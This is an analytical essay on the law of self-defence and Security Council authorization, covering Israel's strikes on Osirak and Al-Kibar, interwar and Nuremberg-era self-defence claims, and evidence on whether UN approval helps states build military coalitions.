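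Blum argued that it was absurd to apply the *Caroline* test in a nuclear age. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, then President of the International Court of Justice, who had once written that it would be a "travesty" of the Charter's purposes to make a state wait for a perhaps fatal first blow. After the vote, Iraq's delegate read out the full passage. Waldock had been describing a state whose appeal to the UN had failed and which faced an attack imminent "within the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*", the condition Blum had left out and was calling absurd. Blum had other authorities, including Myres McDougal of Yale, who had written that the Charter could not require states to be "sitting ducks". Israel's case was competent, but the best-known authority it cited contradicted it. This counts against the idea that both sides can always argue equally well.

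Supporters outside the chamber offered other legal arguments for the raid. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* argued that the reactor was a lawful target because Iraq had chosen to remain at war with Israel. Blum made a similar argument about Iraq's hostility, and Mexico answered that a supposed state of war is no excuse, because the Charter makes all war illegal. A law journal note, *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, started from the narrow reading of Article 2(4). Its author had argued in 1981 that the raid was lawful but that Israel owed Iraq compensation.

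In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel not to repeat it and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But the members had not agreed on why the raid was illegal. Mexico said that no state may claim self-defence unless an armed attack has taken place. In a separate Security Council record of the debate, another delegate complained that Israel had not proved an *imminent* attack, which suggests that proof of one might have helped. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said that the United States based its judgement on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. That reason left room for a strike after diplomacy had failed. It was narrower than the American statement, quoted by Just Security, that military capacity is not by itself a basis for force.

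Politics shaped the response too. Four days before the vote, President Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, advised him in a memorandum titled *Political Strategy for Responding to Israeli Attack* (Allen, 1981) that his administration did not have to make a legal determination. The administration suspended the delivery of four F-16 fighters, according to a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1981), but it would not accept sanctions. The Council agreed that Israel had broken the law, but its resolution included no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on the American veto.

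### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret at Al-Kibar. Syria complained that aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but denied having a reactor. Israel said nothing official for more than a decade. Hardly any government condemned the strike, and the Security Council adopted no resolution. The Lieber Institute places both raids, and Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran, under the Begin Doctrine, Israel's claimed right to stop hostile states in the region from acquiring nuclear weapons.

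The law does not clearly explain why the two strikes were received so differently. They were equally unlawful on the strict reading, since neither Iraq nor Syria had just attacked Israel. On the last-chance reading, Israel's argument was stronger in 2007 because Syria had hidden its reactor from inspectors, while Iraq had declared its own. But it was also weaker because nobody had asked the IAEA to inspect Al-Kibar, and the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, later complained that governments had withheld their information until after the bombing. Israel had again failed to exhaust peaceful means by the standard Kirkpatrick applied in 1981, but this time the United States did not condemn the strike. In April 2008 it published intelligence to show that the building had been a reactor.

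Politics explains more of the difference. Iraq brought a complaint and lobbied for a resolution. Syria could hardly demand redress for a reactor it said did not exist, and other governments had little reason to press a complaint Syria would not make. Israel's silence also let them avoid the subject.

Yet legal considerations help to explain why silence was easier in 2007. When a government publicly claims a right, others may worry that failing to object will look like consent. Mexico told the Council in 1981 that tolerating the raid would implicitly legitimize similar acts against countries like itself. Uganda said it supported the resolution partly because it rejected Israel's "dangerous notion" of self-defence. In 2007 Israel made no public claim for other states to reject. For the same reason, their silence is poor evidence that the law changed. When Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018,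 the legal scholar Elena Chachko warned against assuming that states had accepted a right of pre-emptive self-defence because they had not protested. Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) objected to her suggestion that the strike could still play some role in building such a right.

The comparison suggests that a legal justification does not always reduce criticism. The raid with a long public defence was unanimously condemned, while the one with no defence met almost no condemnation. The raids also differed in secrecy, the victim's conduct and the attacker's relations with other states, so the legal defence may not have caused the condemnation, although it did give fifty speakers arguments to answer.

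### Available arguments and accepted ones

Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, argues for a firmer rule in *The Law Against War*. He accepts that governments make broad claims and asks how other states respond. Much of the dispute, in his view, is about method. An "extensive" approach to customary law gives special weight to what major powers do and lets the rule change quickly. Corten prefers a "restrictive" approach, which asks whether states in general have accepted a new right. He finds that they have not accepted preventive self-defence. The Osirak debate and the General Assembly's votes against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Russia had also justified under Article 51, strongly support his position.

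A state can therefore have a legal argument for using force without other states accepting it. Koskenniemi and Kennedy argue persuasively that such arguments are available, and Corten shows that acceptance is much harder to obtain. His method works best for public claims, because governments have to take a position on them. It has less evidence to draw on when a state uses force and says nothing, or when other states do not respond.

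Resistance may also have weakened. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, concludes that the point at which a state may act in self-defence is still shifting, particularly where terrorist groups or weapons of mass destruction are involved. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, Israel bombed military sites there to keep weapons out of hostile hands. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* lists condemnations from Türkiye, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and a few others. Ben Saul, a UN human rights expert, said there was "absolutely no basis" in law for preventively disarming a disliked country. The response was still much smaller than the one to Osirak, which fits Hurd's account. However, governments that were glad to see the weapons destroyed may have kept quiet without changing their view of the law.

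In *A Response* (2006), Koskenniemi answered critics by restating his theory of structural bias, which holds that no legal solution is more plausible than another, but particular institutions still tend towards particular kinds of outcome. By 2009, in *The politics of international law*, he was "as committed as ever" to indeterminacy but more interested in those biases. They usually favour the status quo, and competent lawyers know them well enough to choose a sympathetic forum.

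This answer makes the thesis more believable and less dramatic. If nearly every government rejects a reading whenever someone openly proposes it, a state planning an air strike gains little from knowing that the reading is logically possible. Koskenniemi would attribute the rejection to the institution's preferences, not to the rule. The difference matters mainly over time, because preferences can shift while the text stays the same. He compares the lawyer to a dancer who never fully controls what the audience takes from the performance. In 1981 Blum addressed a Security Council that had already heard Iraq's complaint and the IAEA's evidence, and Israel had no veto there. A permanent member making the same argument would still have to persuade other governments, but it could veto the resolution.

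## What became of preventive self-defence claims between 1928 and Nuremberg?

States had defended first strikes as self-defence before Israel did. In the 1930s and 1940s Japan, the Soviet Union and Germany each attacked a neighbour and claimed that danger had forced them to. All three had joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most of the world's states renounced war. An international body ruled on each attack.

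### What the signatories told each other

In June 1927 Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, suggested that France and the United States renounce war against each other. Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, responded by offering a treaty that the other powers could also join. France then proposed to ban only "wars of aggression", but Kellogg thought that any attempt to define aggression would ruin the treaty. In the *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), signed in Paris on 27 August, governments condemned war as a way of settling disputes, renounced it as an instrument of national policy and promised to use only peaceful means. They created no court or penalty, and neither of the pact's two main articles mentions self-defence.

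The signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact had dealt with self-defence in letters beforehand. *Mr. Atherton to Sir Austen Chamberlain* (Atherton, 1928), the London copy of the American note of 23 June 1928, quotes a speech in which Kellogg said that every nation was free to defend its territory and "alone is competent to decide" whether that required war. He did not want to define self-defence, because an unscrupulous government could easily arrange events to fit the definition. He relied instead on public opinion, saying that if a state had a good case, "the world will applaud and not condemn its action". Kellogg thus let each state decide whether it needed to fight in self-defence, but assumed that others would judge its decision.

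Stresemann and Chamberlain (1928), the German and British foreign ministers, accepted the American draft treaty on the understanding that it left self-defence intact. Austen Chamberlain added that certain regions were of special and vital interest to Britain, that protecting them against attack was self-defence, and that Britain accepted the treaty only if it kept its freedom of action there. The British Cabinet chose the words "our peace and safety" so that the reservation would also cover a Dominion, or India, that felt concerned in one of these interests. Chamberlain's note did not name the regions, and when a member of parliament asked which ones it meant, a minister declined to add anything (Hansard, 1928).

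Ten days before the signing, Borchard, a Yale law professor, told an audience in Massachusetts that these understandings had turned the treaty into its opposite. In *The Kellogg Treaties Sanction War* (1929), he could hardly conceive of a war from the past century that would not fit the exceptions. He thought that a right of self-defence limited to repelling invasion would have been worth something, but that nobody had agreed to that limit.

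### Manchuria, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-run railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. Japanese troops guarding the line attacked the Chinese garrison and went on to occupy Manchuria. The League of Nations (1933) recorded both sides' accounts. Japan's army said that a patrol of seven men heard the blast, pursued some Chinese soldiers and came under fire from several hundred more. China said the Japanese opened fire without provocation.

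A League commission under Britain's Lord Lytton concluded in 1932 that the damage to the railway did not justify military action, that the Chinese had made no concerted attack, and that Japan's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence. It accepted that Japanese officers on the spot might have thought they were acting in self-defence.

Japan's government answered by quoting the letters of 1928, citing Kellogg on each state's competence to decide when self-defence requires war and Chamberlain on Britain's special regions. It concluded that only the officers on the spot could judge what had happened at Mukden. It also claimed to satisfy Webster's *Caroline* test, since 10,400 Japanese soldiers faced some 220,000 Chinese. But even on Japan's account, the alleged attack had occurred in one place. Japan had moved at once along 1,100 kilometres of railway on the much more speculative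 claim that the Chinese might attack elsewhere.

The League's Assembly rejected Japan's self-defence claim in February 1933. Its report repeated Lytton's concession that the officers may have believed they were acting in self-defence, as Time's *The League World v Japan* noted, but judged the operations by a standard that did not depend on the officers' beliefs. United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria* reported another finding, that even genuine self-defence would not have released Japan from its duties under the League's Covenant. The vote was 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining. Thirteen other members stayed away or did not vote, according to Time's *The League Crushing Verdict*. The United States, which had never joined the League, declared itself in "general accord" with the conclusions, although less than five years earlier it had said that each state alone decides whether self-defence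 is necessary.

Japan's argument won it no votes, but it helped somewhat in London. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that Japan's action did not in the least resemble an ordinary invasion, because Japan had exceptional rights to strips of territory there. Britain then suspended new arms licences for both Japan and China but let existing contracts stand, although Japan was far better armed. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945. When it invaded the rest of China in 1937, the League again rejected its claim of self-defence and this time also found a breach of the pact, in a passage that Hansard (1938) reproduces. After the war, the Tokyo tribunal found that Japanese officers had planned the Mukden explosion themselves. Kellogg had worried about this kind of arranged event, and leaving self-defence undefined had not prevented it.

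### Finland, 1939

The Soviet Union wanted to move the Finnish border, about thirty kilometres from Leningrad, farther from the city and to lease a naval base on the Finnish coast. Finland refused. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government said that Finnish artillery had killed Soviet soldiers in the border village of Mainila. Finland denied it and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union instead renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and attacked on 30 November. In a broadcast the night before, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet premier and foreign minister, said that the only aim was the security of the Soviet Union, and above all of Leningrad.

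When Finland appealed to the League, Molotov changed the argument and replied that there was no war, because the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty of friendship with the "people's government" of Finland, a group of Finnish communists. Moscow had installed them in a border town a day after the invasion began. The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December, the only time it expelled a member. Other countries sent some arms and volunteers, but in March 1940 Finland had to give up about a tenth of its territory.

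### Norway, 1940

Germany invaded Norway and Denmark on 9 April 1940. In the *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), it accused Britain of carrying the naval war into neutral waters and claimed to be protecting the north against an Allied occupation. When the Allies tried the surviving German leaders at Nuremberg, the defence argued that Germany had been compelled to forestall an Allied landing. *Remembering the Caroline* describes the judges' answer as the first thorough treatment of self-defence after the war.

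The International Military Tribunal, in its judgment of 1946, held that "preventive action" on foreign soil, which lawyers would now call anticipatory self-defence, was lawful only if it met Webster's *Caroline* test of instant necessity. The judges then examined German records. In October 1939 Admiral Erich Raeder, the commander of the navy, had written a memorandum on gaining bases in Norway, which discussed improving Germany's strategic position but did not mention forestalling the Allies. On 13 March 1940 General Alfred Jodl noted in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse" for the Norwegian operation, and the next day that Hitler had not yet decided what reason to give. Some printings of the judgment give "justification" as a possible translation instead of "excuse", which would make the first entry less damning, but the second is hard to read innocently in any translation.

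Documents that the Germans captured later showed that Britain and France did intend to mine Norwegian waters and occupy harbours, and had postponed the start from 5 to 8 April. The judges replied that Germany had made its own plans long before and that the Allied plans did not cause the invasion. That finding about motive is open to some doubt. Hitler's directive of 1 March listed preventing "British encroachment" on Scandinavia among its aims, alongside securing Swedish iron ore and better bases against Britain. Ziemke, in *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, writes that Hitler took six months to move from near indifference to determination, so a navy memorandum from October is weak evidence of what he wanted in March.

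The finding about imminence is much stronger. On 23 March the naval staff recorded that it did not expect a mass British move into Norwegian waters at present, and three days later an admiral wrote that a British landing was "not considered serious". The Germans were therefore trying, at most, to prevent an occupation at some future date. Documents they captured after invading could not support their claim of self-defence, because a government has to judge necessity on what it knows when it acts.

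The defence also used the letters of 1928 to argue that Germany's decision was conclusive, since many signatories had reserved the right to judge their own self-defence. The judges held that a claim of self-defence "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if international law was ever to be enforced. The word "ultimately" means that a state may act before anyone has ruled, as it must be able to do if an attack is coming, but that its own judgment is not final.

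### Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor

The defendants also argued that Germany had attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 because the Soviet Union was preparing to attack Germany. The judges found it impossible to believe that anyone had honestly thought so. Germany's own ambassador in Moscow had reported that the Soviet Union would fight only if attacked. German officials had meanwhile made plans, unrelated to stopping an attack, to partition the Soviet Union, feed the German army from its land and let millions of people starve. When considering the invasion of Norway, the judges had weighed the danger that Germany claimed to face, but here they concluded that the defence had made it up.

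At their trial in Tokyo, Japan's leaders argued that the American, British and Dutch embargoes of 1941 had left their country no choice but to fight. The judges answered in 1948 that the embargoes were meant to make Japan give up its aggression in China, and that Japan had attacked in order to seize the other powers' possessions. They agreed with the Nuremberg judges, and explained more fully, that a threatened state may decide for itself in the first instance whether it must act in self-defence, but that its decision is not final even on the most liberal reading of the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The tribunal also accepted that a state could act before it was attacked. The Netherlands had declared war on Japan before Japanese forces reached the Dutch East Indies, and the tribunal treated this as self-defence because the Dutch knew that an attack was imminent.

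Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, dissented and would have acquitted every defendant. His reasoning, close to Borchard's, was that if each state could decide for itself what self-defence required, the pact had not made any war illegal.

### A licence or a standard?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt had also concluded that the pact authorized war, since its signatories could claim the exceptions for themselves and attack their enemies for breaking the ban. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro instead credit the pact with ending an order in which conquest was legal. The historian Stephen Wertheim takes up Schmitt's point against them in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XXI-15*, a set of reviews of the book with their reply. He adds that the ban gave powerful states a new reason for war, namely enforcing the law.

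The cases support Schmitt and Borchard on what governments could plead. Japan and Germany both invoked the reservations against the states that had written them. If the reservations had been a true licence, those pleas should have succeeded, but they failed before the League and both tribunals.

It is less clear how much the pact contributed to the convictions. *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War*, Max Boot's sceptical New York Times review of the book, points out that Hathaway and Shapiro themselves report that the Nuremberg judges preferred another theory, that one may punish evil acts even if they were not crimes at the time. The judgment contains both arguments. The judges considered themselves bound by the tribunal's own charter, so they did not strictly need the pact. They added that people who attack their neighbours in defiance of treaties must know that they are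 doing wrong, and that the pact, which bound 63 states in 1939, strongly reinforced this view. Boot's point therefore makes the pact less important to the convictions, but not irrelevant. The pact gave the judges no way to decide whether the invasion of Norway was defensive, so they went back to Webster's letter of 1841 for that question.

Hathaway and Shapiro also argue that the pact reduced conquest. They count about 1.2 conquests a year from 1816 to 1928 and 0.26 a year after 1948, with the territory taken each year falling from roughly 295,000 to 15,000 square kilometres. From 1929 to 1948, the numbers fell only slightly. Wertheim objects that the pact was meant to end all aggressive war, not only conquest. John Mueller, a political scientist, thinks that the First World War had already turned people against war and that the world would have looked much the same without the pact. Hathaway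 and Shapiro reply that when two fires burn down a house, each is a cause even if the other would have been enough. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that the figures cannot show what the pact did by itself. Their better evidence is that in 1932 Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, cited the pact when he refused to recognize Japan's gains in Manchuria, and the League's members followed him.

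### Judging the losers

Mueller calls Nuremberg victor's justice, and notes that Stalin, Hitler's accomplice in 1939, was not on trial. A Soviet judge sat on the bench less than seven years after the League had expelled his country for invading Finland. Britain, which also supplied a judge, had mined Norway's waters the day before the Germans landed. The judges made no allowance for Allied conduct when they ruled on the decision to go to war, but they did when they sentenced Admiral Karl Dönitz. They declined to base his sentence on his unrestricted submarine warfare, because Britain and the United States had waged it too.

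This is a serious complaint about who stood trial, but it does not strengthen the German plea over Norway. The evidence against that plea came from German diaries and orders, and even if the Allies had invaded Norway, Raeder's search for bases would not have become self-defence. The League had already ruled against Japan and expelled the Soviet Union while both were winning. Punishment, and access to the secret papers that exposed the real motives, depended on defeat. Hitler had counted on avoiding both. In November 1939 he told his commanders that breaching Belgian and Dutch neutrality was meaningless, because "no one will question that when we have won".

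## Does Security Council approval make coalitions easier to build?

Japan, the Soviet Union and Germany each had to justify a war they had already begun. Since 1945, governments have been able to ask the Security Council for permission first, and powerful states often do so even when they could win alone. The United States supplied most of the forces that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and its partners were something of a military burden, yet it first spent almost four months collecting Council resolutions. In *Coercion Through IOs* (international organizations), the political scientist Alexander Thompson (2006) explains seeking approval as a way of informing foreigners. Other governments cannot see what a powerful state really wants, and a vote by countries that do not share its interests gives them some evidence.

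### What a vote reveals

According to Thompson, foreign leaders mainly want to know how far the attacker means to go. A state that only wants to expel an invader threatens nobody else, but one that wants permanent bases or a new government in the target country may threaten the neighbours. Both will say their aims are limited, so foreign leaders learn little from that assurance.

Suppose a leader thinks an attacker's aims are equally likely to be limited or aggressive, so that out of 100 such campaigns, 50 would be of each kind. In this hypothetical example, a council whose members have different interests approves 80% of the limited campaigns and 20% of the aggressive ones. Of the 50 campaigns it approves, 40 are limited, so its approval raises the leader's belief in limited aims from 50% to 80%. A council of the attacker's friends approves 90% of the limited campaigns and 70% of the aggressive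 ones. Of the 80 it approves, 45 are limited, so its approval raises the belief only to about 56%. The friends' approval is weaker evidence because they would have approved most of the aggressive campaigns too. A leader who wanted to be 75% sure before lending an airfield would lend it after the first council's approval but not after the second's. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

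Terrence Chapman's *Securing Approval* (2011) extended this reasoning to refusals. As Matsumura and Tago (2019) summarize his argument in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, people learn little from a habitual opponent's veto because they expected it, but they take an ally's veto as a warning. If an opponent approves 20% of limited campaigns and 2% of aggressive ones, its refusal lowers the leader's belief that the campaign is limited only from 50% to 45%, while its approval would raise it to 91%. A refusal by the council of friends lowers it to 25%.

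Asking for approval also has drawbacks. Thompson lists lost freedom of action, the effort of bargaining, delay, and closer scrutiny afterwards. A state with large ambitions has more to lose from all of these, so it is more likely not to ask. If every state with limited aims went to the council but only half of the aggressive ones did, the request alone would raise the leader's belief that a state's aims were limited to 67%, before any vote.

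Thompson thinks the public in other countries needs a different kind of information, about whether the war will have good consequences. Few voters study a distant war, so they use the Council's decision as a shortcut for judging this. If the decision reassures them, their leaders can help without facing a political backlash at home.

### Other reasons a vote might matter

The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that the Council works as an elite pact, an understanding among major powers about how far any of them may go. On his account, governments want to know whether the other powers will tolerate a war or resist it, and a Council vote lets them all form the same expectation. They do not look to the Council for an independent judgment on the war's merits. Approval could therefore reassure even a government that thought the attacker's aims were extensive, because the war would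 be less likely to set the great powers against each other.

In work separate from his argument about the permissive Charter, Hurd says the Council has symbolic authority. Governments and citizens believe it has the right to decide, and a state that acts in its name gains some of its legitimacy. People then support an approved war because they think approval makes it right.

A less high-minded explanation is that partners are paid to join. *Buying Allies* (Henke 2019) distinguishes subsidies for deploying troops from political side deals, in which a partner gets a concession on an unrelated matter. Its evidence comes from interviews and hundreds of declassified documents on seven operations, including both wars against Iraq. The states that most want the coalition generally provide the money. According to *Buying Allies*, the most likely recipients include countries that could not otherwise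 afford to deploy. *The Politics of Diplomacy* (Henke 2017) argues that Washington's many institutional ties with other countries help its officials learn what each potential partner wants, including economic and political benefits unrelated to the war.

Payment and approval are hard to separate, because a state can buy votes as well as troops. Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side payments to Council members. If such offers raised the mixed council's approval rates to 90% for limited campaigns and 60% for aggressive ones, its approval would raise belief that a campaign is limited to only 60%, hardly more than the friends' vote did. Governments nonetheless often bargain for more than the nine votes they need. A tenth vote doesn't make a war any more legal, so they must expect a broad majority to impress somebody.

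Thompson tried to separate information from legitimacy with two pieces of evidence from 1990, but neither weakens Hurd's argument much. In France, 75% of people approved of using force, but only 42% approved of French participation. Thompson reasons that people who thought the war legitimate would have felt obliged to join it, but many people think a war is right and still prefer that others fight it. He also searched 325 pages of Council speeches and found only one passage that approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. But delegates repeatedly said that the Council expressed the "will" of the international community, which sounds at least as much like a claim to authority as a report on American intentions.

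### What moves public opinion

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, measured how far Americans rallied behind their president in every militarized dispute with another state from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that Council support added as many as nine points to presidential approval. Support from regional organizations had no significant effect, which is consistent with the idea that a mixed membership matters. However, the Council rarely backed force during the Cold War, and the wars it did back may have been easier to justify to the public for reasons the controls did not capture.

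Experiments avoid that problem by assigning the Council's decision at random. In *An 'A' for Effort* (2013), Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda surveyed about 2,000 people in Japan on hypothetical American operations. In the main scenario, a dictator in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country was killing demonstrators, and the United States had asked the Council to authorize "all necessary measures". Tago reports in *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015) that support was about as high after a Russian or Chinese veto as after approval, but fell if the United States withdrew its draft. In a related experiment, adding other countries' forces to the operation made no significant difference.

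Matsumura and Tago reused the scenario in 2014 with 2,149 people and added vetoes by American allies.

| What happened in the Council | Approved of the US attack | Approved of sending Japanese forces |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | 52% | 38% |
| Russian veto | 51% | 35% |
| Chinese veto | 48% | 30% |
| British veto | 41% | 25% |
| French veto | 38% | 23% |
| US withdrew its draft | 36% | 23% |

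This is close to what Chapman predicted for refusals. The pattern also counts against a purely legal explanation, since an attack is equally unauthorized after a Russian veto or a French one. The evidence was weaker for Chapman's other prediction, that an opponent's approval should be especially persuasive. In a second experiment in 2018, reminding people that Russia and China rarely vote for such resolutions did not increase their support. But this was a weak test, because both groups already knew that the vote had been unanimous.

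The experiments fit Thompson's account of publics less well. The Council's decision changed whether people thought the war was legitimate, served international society and served American interests. It also changed beliefs about the war's legality, although Tago had earlier reported no such effect. It did not change people's expectations of the war's cost, length or death toll. People apparently drew conclusions about American motives, which Thompson expected mainly of foreign leaders, and about right and wrong, as Hurd would expect.

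*Social Cues* (Chu 2025) poses a more serious challenge, using historical polls and nine surveys and experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. For humanitarian interventions, it compares the Council's endorsement with that of NATO, which is much closer to the council of friends. Among Americans, NATO's endorsement raised support even when the Council had already approved, but the Council's endorsement added little once NATO had approved. The results in Japan were similar. British members of parliament preferred an intervention with only NATO's approval to one with only the Council's. In Egypt, neither body's endorsement significantly affected opinion, but the Arab League's did. Chu concludes that people take their cue from countries they see as part of their own group, and that approval matters because they learn from it what that group considers proper.

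Chu and Chapman may both be right about allies. A French veto could alarm Japanese voters because France has good information and no wish to obstruct Washington, or because France is a fellow democracy. The finding about NATO is harder to fit into the information theory, under which approval from friends should tell observers little. But Chu's evidence concerns rescue missions, where observers may worry less about conquest. The Council's mixed membership could still matter more in a war over territory or weapons.

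*Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* (2026), a Stanford Japan Barometer study prompted by the war on Iran, measured support for sending Japanese forces to the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Support averaged 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. Telling people that they depended on the region's oil raised the average by 0.12 points, or by 0.28 when the message also recommended diplomacy instead. Arguments about whether Japanese law allowed the deployment had almost no effect, and the same was true of a message saying that many observers considered the American strikes illegal. The study did not test Council approval, but its results suggest that a contested legal argument is no substitute for a Council vote in building public support, at least among people who are thinking about their own country's troops and fuel.

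### The coalitions of 1991 and 2003

The two wars against Iraq provide more direct evidence on coalitions than surveys do, because survey respondents do not decide whether a country lends its airfields. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab government in the emerging coalition except Britain's had made Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. President François Mitterrand of France thought that Article 51 of the UN Charter already made the war lawful, but told US Secretary of State James Baker that "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers". The Council authorized force in Resolution 678 on 29 November.

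Over the whole crisis, almost forty countries sent military or medical personnel and more than twenty sent equipment. Some of them, including Egypt, Syria and France, had sent troops to help defend Saudi Arabia well before that vote, so they made only the offensive conditional on Council approval. Foreign governments also gave the United States about $54 billion. Saudi Arabia paid $16.8 billion, Kuwait $16.1 billion, Japan $10 billion, Germany $6.5 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion. More than two-thirds of the money came from three Gulf monarchies that had an obvious interest in defeating Iraq, with or without Council approval. The Japanese and German payments are better evidence for the value of approval, because both governments faced constitutional and cultural objections to supporting a war and justified the money at home as a contribution to a UN effort.

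In 2003 the United States and Britain failed to get a new Security Council resolution and argued that the old ones were enough. The United States named almost fifty supporting countries, but only Britain (about 45,000 troops), Australia (about 2,000) and Poland (about 200) joined it in sending combat troops to the invasion. Nobody organized a drive for financial contributions like the one in 1991, and American taxpayers bore most of the cost. The United States had less trouble getting access to bases than getting troops or money. The main invasion force assembled in Kuwait, and Germany, which opposed the war, let American forces keep using their bases there and German airspace. But Turkey, which had let the coalition operate from its territory in 1991, refused in 2003 to let American ground troops invade from there.

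Public opinion differed just as sharply. About 70% of Western Europeans had supported intervention in 1990, compared with 19% of Europeans in a January 2003 poll. Slovakia was the only one of the thirty countries polled where more people supported than opposed an American attack without UN approval. When pollsters asked about joining a war that the Council had approved, supporters outnumbered opponents in fifteen countries. These answers suggest that approval would have helped, although support expressed in a poll may not last once a war requires sacrifices.

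The two Iraq wars differed in more than authorization. In 1990 Iraq had annexed Kuwait, and the coalition promised to restore the status quo. In 2003 the United States meant to overthrow a government while UN inspectors were still looking for the weapons it was accused of hiding. Arab rulers who had feared Iraq in 1990 now worried about which country the United States would target next. Any of these differences could have reduced both support in the Council and troop contributions, so one cannot attribute the whole difference between the coalitions to the missing resolution. NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo also suggests that other factors matter. The allies stayed together without the Council's approval, and many governments called the war legitimate though illegal.

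Thompson rejects the idea that the Council merely ratified support that already existed, and his best argument is about timing. Most of the eventual partners were still deeply reluctant in the autumn of 1990, when Kuwait was already occupied and the case for helping it was plain, and they said what would change their minds. This argument is persuasive for France and probably for the Soviet Union. But insisting on a resolution also gave Council members influence over when the war would start and what its aims would be, and a government may demand a vote to gain that influence rather than because it lacks information.

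Even a disputed link to the Council may have helped the United States in 2003. In Pacific Forum's *A view from Tokyo* (2026), a former Japanese diplomat recalls that Washington won some understanding and support by citing the 1990 resolution. This is one official's recollection, and Japan had strong reasons to stay close to the United States.

### A restraint or a price?

Seeking approval changed American conduct in 1990. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq on 6 August, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to immediately stop ships that were breaking it. Baker persuaded President George H. W. Bush to wait, for fear of losing Soviet support, and ships kept passing through the blockade until the Council authorized enforcement on 25 August. China, France and the Soviet Union also replaced the loose American wording, "minimum use of force", with a stricter formula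 that tied force to the circumstances of each case. In November the Soviet Union asked to give Iraq until 31 January to leave Kuwait, the Americans wanted an earlier deadline, and they settled on a French compromise of 15 January. Bush worried that the delay would give the Iraqi army time to dig in and lead to more deaths.

The resolutions may have restrained the aims of the war most of all. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what they allowed, and Colin Powell, then his senior military officer, confirmed that Bush had felt bound by them. But Bush also had practical reasons to stop, including the cost of an occupation and the danger of a power vacuum. And because critics say he stopped too soon, he had some interest in pointing to a legal limit. The mandate probably reinforced a decision that he had other reasons to make.

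None of this shows that a refusal would have stopped the war. Thatcher had urged Bush to go to war "on our own terms", and his son did so in 2003. A state that can fight alone can still act after a refusal, but it gets fewer troops, less money and less access from partners. A refusal may stop a state that needs partners to fight. Thompson reports that Germany, Japan and Canada will not join an intervention without a mandate from some international body.

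Financial aid is not always enough to win a state's support. In early 2003 the United States offered Turkey billions of dollars in grants and loans if it let US troops attack Iraq from the north. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. The invasion began from the south less than three weeks later. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a UN resolution would have moved public opinion enough to let Turkey provide the base. But the vote was so close that many other things might also have changed the result.

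## How far can a Security Council mandate be stretched?

A Security Council resolution that might have won over Turkey in 2003 would have given the Iraq war a legal basis, but it would not have settled how much force the coalition could use or for what ends. Those limits depend on a few lines of text, which diplomats often negotiate in a hurry and the intervening governments then interpret for themselves. In March 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya. Seven months later, NATO aircraft struck the convoy of the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels then captured and killed him. Russia and China still cite Libya when they vote against other resolutions.

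### How diplomats write a mandate

One or more Council members, known as penholders, circulate a first draft and revise it as the others object. When they think they have agreement, they set a deadline, and the text stands unless another member "breaks silence" by objecting before then. They then put the final version "in blue", which means it is ready for a vote.

Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how Bahrain sought the Council's help to reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war on Iran. Bahrain's first draft resolution, of 21 March 2026, would have let states use "all necessary means" in and around the strait until the Council decided otherwise. Under pressure from other members, Bahrain dropped the reference to Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that deals with enforcement. It also narrowed the area, added a time limit of at least six months and then,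 at France's suggestion, changed "all necessary means" to "all defensive means necessary". The draft put to a vote on 7 April had no time limit, because it only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships, and did not authorize any action. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

When the Council authorizes "all necessary measures", it states a purpose and leaves the means to the intervening governments. A list of permitted targets would soon be out of date, and anything missing from it would look forbidden. The only limit in the phrase itself is the word "necessary", and the intervening governments are the first to judge what that covers.

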